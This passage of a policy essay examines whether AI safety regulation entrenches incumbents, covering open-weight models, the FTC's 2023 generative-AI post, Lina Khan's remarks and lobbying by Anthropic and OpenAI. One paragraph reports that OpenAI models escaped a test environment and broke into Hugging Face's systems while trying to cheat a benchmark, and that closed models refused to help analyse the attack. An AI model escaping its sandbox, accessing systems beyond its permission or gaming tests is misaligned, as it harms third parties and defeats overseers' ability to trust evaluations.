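Sacks and other critics said closer scrutiny of open models could amount to regulatory capture, because safety rules might entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. An OpenAI spokesperson answered that progress in Chinese open models was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework for evaluating new models quickly. OpenAI had not explained how open models would fit into that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*.

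In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban. He agreed that banning American companies from using these models would protect US AI companies from competition, but denied that this had ever been his goal. He also thought such a ban would fail as a safety measure, because people planning cyberattacks or biological attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and welcomed proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities.

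Amodei's testing proposal is much easier on newcomers than a ban by the fixed-cost measure. The developer of a capable open model would still have to pay for tests on something it gives away, and might fail them over a problem that a closed lab could fix after release. Amodei also asked for a crackdown on industrial-scale *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs). Advocates of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions on independently developed models. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, overstated Amodei's request by accusing the company of wanting to ban "everything that makes [open models] good". But limits on distillation would protect Anthropic's business more directly than safety tests would.

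That month, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, commercial closed models refused to help on security grounds, so it used open models that it could run itself. The break-in is a reason to test powerful models whether or not anyone plans to release their weights, but Hugging Face's use of open models supports the letter's claim that such models benefit defenders.

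Safety measures do not always favour the large labs. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on specific Anthropic models, the first such measure aimed at models instead of chips, according to The Next Web. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and said that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had the same capability. If so, the order put one large lab at a disadvantage to competitors that it did not restrict.

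Critics have also accused Anthropic of asking for too little regulation. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered a draft federal bill from Anthropic weaker than the main bill already before Congress. That criticism is closer to what Wei and colleagues' experts had feared than to Sacks's charge. However, Anthropic had earlier endorsed a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months and penalize companies that did not comply, while OpenAI endorsed a weaker version.

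### When a rule that helps incumbents is still justified

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, applies the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists" to AI. The name refers to bans on selling alcohol, which Baptists believed in and bootleggers made money from. In this account, safety advocates are the Baptists, and their sincere campaign can help companies that want less competition.

The theory explains how a bad rule can attract respectable support, but a good rule can attract the same coalition, and the lobbyists' motives don't affect whether a rule does more good than harm. Suppose a testing rule drives one lab out of business, and the loss of competition costs customers $200 million a year. If the rule also cuts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the expected saving is $1 billion a year, so the rule is worth having even though the surviving labs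 profit from it. If it cuts the chance by only 0.01 points, the expected saving is $100 million a year, and the rule does more harm than good.

The reduction in risk is hard to estimate. Amodei argues that biology may favour attackers, because a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while building defences takes years even in the best case. The signatories of the open-weights letter think that wide access helps defenders. Both sides have money at stake, so pointing out a motive cannot settle the question. Anthropic's profits do not explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, also supported SB 1047.

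Vipra and Korinek noted that competition may push AI labs to release products sooner and spend less on safety research, and that a more concentrated market might ease that pressure. They did not see this as a reason to favor monopoly, which raises prices and leaves many businesses exposed to the failure of a single model.

A company's motives matter when it supplies the evidence. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do and often withhold important information. A regulator that relies on a lab's account of the danger may adopt a rule that suits the lab, whether the account exaggerates or understates the risk. Independent testers can check that account if they do not depend on the same labs for income.

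## How the post has been cited, and what Khan's FTC said later

People cite the FTC post for its argument about who controls data, talent and compute. Non-exhaustive searches found no published source that credits the post with a warning about regulation. The confusion more likely comes from a November 2023 speech in which Khan repeated an investor's complaint that powerful firms bend regulation in their favour.

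Early accounts of the post, such as those by Reuters and Troutman Pepper, described a warning about business conduct.

### Critics who cite the post

Samuel Crombie, a former product manager at Microsoft AI, and Jack Nicastro of the Foundation for Economic Education wrote the Econlib essay that faulted the staff for ignoring collusion aided by government. They wrote it at least a year after the post, since it mentions OpenAI's deal to put ChatGPT into Apple's products. In their view, the licences and tests that Altman had proposed to the Senate were simply "hurdles, obstacles, and barriers to entry". They wrote that a newcomer already had to buy chips at about $40,000 each, and that regulatory capture would make entry "virtually impossible".

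Crombie and Nicastro also disagreed with what the post does say. The FTC staff had worried about bundling. The two writers counted the Apple deal as a form of bundling but argued that it left companies and customers better off overall, whereas capture would leave them worse off. If the post had contained a warning about regulation, they would have had good reason to quote it. Their complaint that it was missing is the best evidence against the popular version.

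In *The FTC Should Avoid Unduly Restricting the US AI Industry*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Stevens argued that the agency should do less. Stevens quoted the staff's statement that the "high cost of entry" to pre-training might leave the best models with a few incumbents, and replied that OpenAI and Midjourney, both new companies, had started the boom in generative AI ahead of their established rivals. Stevens added that the staff themselves had described open-source image models overtaking the closed ones.

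That last point is less of a contradiction than Stevens suggests. In the sentence after the one Stevens quotes, the staff named free pre-trained models as something that might change the outcome. Stevens also warned that a blanket ban on adding AI to existing products would slow its adoption, but the staff had proposed no such ban. Stevens defended established companies' ability to hire better people, but the staff had objected to companies that stop people from leaving.

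Stevens's better objection was that neither the FTC nor the Justice Department had pointed to any actual anticompetitive behaviour in AI. The post is indeed mostly about what companies "may" or "could" do. Stevens also defended size itself, citing a 2021 OECD study in which a 10% rise in market concentration was associated with a 2.3% fall in prices. The figure doesn't show that concentration caused the fall, and it predates the market for chatbots. The restrictions in Stevens's title are antitrust measures, and the article does not discuss safety rules.

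Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technologies, came closer to joining the two arguments. In *The Vibrant AI Competitive Landscape*, his testimony to a House antitrust subcommittee on 2 April 2025, Chilson (2025) called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI. He cited the FTC post in making this case, but as an example of official hostility to AI. He complained that the post ignored the technology's "obvious disruptive procompetitive effects" and offered a "laundry list" of possible harms.

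Chilson relied on the economist George Stigler for the claim that regulation protects incumbents. Stigler argued in 1971 that established firms use their political influence to shape rules that keep competitors out. By the time Chilson wrote, state legislatures had taken up more than 900 AI bills that year, and he feared a patchwork of conflicting requirements that only the largest companies could afford to meet. A hurried reader might attribute Chilson's argument to the FTC because a footnote citing the agency appears under a heading about overregulation, though there is no evidence that anyone did.

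His complaint about the post is partly fair. The staff did not mention one of his main examples of competition, that ChatGPT had caught the largest technology companies by surprise. But they did describe one procompetitive effect, the rapid spread of open-source image models.

Chilson also agreed with the FTC staff more than his tone suggests. He warned that overly strict data rules favour "incumbents with substantial amounts of data", and he asked Congress to release federal datasets so that smaller firms could compete. Both points depend on the idea that a lack of data holds newcomers back. The warning about data rules resembles the staff's aside about healthcare and finance, but Chilson did not cite the post for it. He treated Khan's FTC as an ally on open models, citing a July 2024 post by FTC staff and a message from Khan on X, alongside one from J.D. Vance, to show that politicians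 of both parties saw open models' benefits.

### Similar arguments that do not cite the post

Abbott and Marar dispute the FTC's view that data is a barrier to entry, but they cite the agency's study of cloud partnerships and its October 2023 comment to the US Copyright Office, not the June post. The law firm Foley & Lardner summarised the comment in *FTC Weighs in on Threats to Competition from Artificial Intelligence*. The FTC told the Copyright Office that AI's growing importance "may further lock in the market dominance of large incumbent technology firms". People attribute a similar sentence to the June post, but in that version regulation, rather than AI, locks in the incumbents.

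Abbott and Marar do warn that AI rules could invite capture and raise barriers to entry, but they take the point from other writers. These include John Yun, who wrote the essay "The Folly of AI Regulation", and Michael Cannon of the Cato Institute, who had made the fixed-cost argument in an article on consolidation among providers.

Their main evidence is the GDPR, which led companies to increase their privacy offices' budgets by an average of 29%. The GDPR is a reasonable warning about compliance costs in general but a weaker guide to AI safety rules, because it applies to small companies that a law with thresholds like SB 53's would exempt from its full duties.

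The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for strict rules on powerful AI, drew the opposite conclusion from an analysis much like the FTC staff's. *Competition in Generative AI*, its March 2024 response to a European Commission consultation on competition, does not cite the FTC post in any of its 141 notes. The institute wrote that Nvidia had 90% of the market for AI graphics processors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together had two-thirds of cloud computing. It shared the staff's concerns about bundling and about cloud companies that compete with their own customers.

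The institute was less hopeful than the FTC staff about open models. The leading ones still depended on large technology companies for computing power. Meta's licence for Llama 2 also required app developers with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission, which Meta could refuse.

The Future of Life Institute's main example was Mistral, a French startup that released open models. The EU's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk if its developer used at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train it. The French government wanted to raise that threshold tenfold, partly because it feared Mistral would reach it within a year. Mistral then made a deal with Microsoft, which agreed to invest €15 million and provide supercomputers for training. The institute concluded that only a company with an incumbent's backing could reach the threshold, and that the EU should therefore leave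 it unchanged.

The deal is weak evidence for that conclusion. Mistral had already raised €385 million, some of it from American venture capital firms, so Microsoft's money was a small addition. Access to Microsoft's computers and customers probably mattered more. Even if every startup above the threshold depends on an incumbent, that dependence doesn't reduce what the startup must pay to comply.

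The institute also made a different capture argument, warning that large companies could use a startup that depends on them as a sympathetic voice when they lobby for lighter safety rules. Gurley, Chilson and Andreessen Horowitz fear instead that incumbents will ask for strict rules to hurt startups.

It recommended regulating large cloud companies and model developers like public utilities, requiring them to treat customers equally and ensure safety and security. It also asked the Commission to consider barring companies from owning both general-purpose models and the platforms that let them abuse that position. The institute argued that competition makes safety rules easier to enforce, because a monopolist can become "too big to regulate" and treat fines as an operating expense.

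### Bill Gurley's talk and Khan's answer

On 12 September 2023, less than three months after the FTC post, the venture capitalist Bill Gurley got an audience in Los Angeles to shout "Regulation is the friend of the incumbent!" *Bill Gurley rails against regulatory capture in AI* (Mollman, 2023) describes the talk. Gurley, a partner at Benchmark, had invested in Tropos Networks, whose technology hundreds of mayors hoped to use for free wi-fi in their city centres. He said Verizon and Comcast responded by sending lobbyists to push protective bills through Pennsylvania's legislature, and that other states soon had similar laws.

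Gurley then turned to AI and showed the audience a headline about Altman's Senate testimony. He accused incumbents of "spreading a negative open-source message" because they knew open models were their biggest threat. He ended by saying that Silicon Valley had succeeded because it was so far from Washington. Mollman pointed out that venture capitalists may profit if the startups they fund can challenge the leaders, and recalled another investor, Marc Andreessen, warning about "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors". The warning dates from June 2023, the same month as the FTC post, so the two are easy to confuse.

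In remarks at Stanford on 2 November 2023, Khan discussed Gurley's talk. She said he had told stories of powerful firms using their influence "to tilt laws and regulation in their favor", often at smaller companies' expense (Khan, 2023, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*). She was summarising his view, which she called "provocative" and went on to argue with. Out of context, the passage could be mistaken for the FTC chair's own warning that regulation helps incumbents, especially as it dates from the same year as the FTC's post.

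Khan replied that government had been "a key ingredient in Silicon Valley's success". A 1956 settlement with the Justice Department required AT&T to license its existing patents for free, and Khan cited research showing that young and small companies built on them. In 1998 the government sued Microsoft over tactics meant to lock out new firms, and she argued that the suit made room for Google. She said the question was not whether but "how government shapes markets and towards what ends".

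Khan's examples don't refute Gurley. He had complained about laws that incumbents helped to write, and she answered mostly with government lawsuits against incumbents. The government can do both. She came closest to defending a general rule when she mentioned California's refusal to enforce non-compete clauses, which some people credit for the Valley's growth. She did not say whether a licence for AI models would help or hurt startups.

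The harmful regulators Khan described at Stanford were companies. She said fair competition should decide who wins, rather than gatekeepers acting as "de-facto private regulators". On AI, she kept to her staff's argument from June about firms that control cloud services and chips.

### Khan on open-weight models

On 25 July 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Khan spoke in San Francisco at Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups. She said that open-weight models could spare startups the expense of training their own and protect founders from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", such as a sudden rise in the price of using a closed model (Khan, 2024, *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan*).

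Khan also named three problems with open models. The first was the "open first, closed later" tactic from the 2023 post. As an example, she cited the FTC's lawsuit against Meta, in which the agency alleged that the company had let outside developers build apps that worked with Facebook, then restricted those that challenged it. She also warned that a developer could publish a model's weights under a licence that stopped others from seriously competing. Her last concern was crime, as people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent.

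The prepared text does not mention SB 1047 or the catastrophic risks the bill was meant to address. Opponents of the bill could quote Khan's praise for open models, and supporters could quote her call to be "clear-eyed about the risks". Khan did not say in either remark whether the law should require developers to test a model before releasing it.

### The posts the FTC removed

The July 2024 staff post that Chilson cited, "On Open-Weights Foundation Models", is no longer on the FTC's site. WIRED reported in October 2025 that the agency, by then under Ferguson, had taken down at least three AI posts by Khan's staff. According to Gizmodo, the open-weights post disappeared in September. Two others, "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI" and "AI and the Risk of Consumer Harm", had disappeared in August. In the latter, staff urged companies to protect the public from harms such as fraud and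 illegal discrimination "before their tools become a future FTC case study", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts*.

These removals followed a larger one in March 2025, when the agency deleted more than 300 posts. An FTC source told WIRED that removing Khan-era posts raised "serious compliance concerns" under two federal laws on government records and data. Common Dreams noted that the agency's leaders under Biden had instead put warning labels on earlier guidance they disagreed with.

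The FTC gave no explanation. The post on open weights is the oddest choice, because the Trump administration's own AI Action Plan encouraged companies to release open models. The plan also called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Khan, to make sure they did not "unduly burden AI innovation".

A copy of the FTC's blog index from 1 June 2025 lists the June 2023 post directly below "Consumers Are Voicing Concerns About AI". A copy from 31 December 2025 still lists the June 2023 post but no longer includes the one about consumers. The full text of the June 2023 post was on the FTC site on 27 April 2026, and the post remained in the archive that August. Ferguson may have kept it because he shares the worry about large technology companies controlling AI developers, but the agency has not said so.
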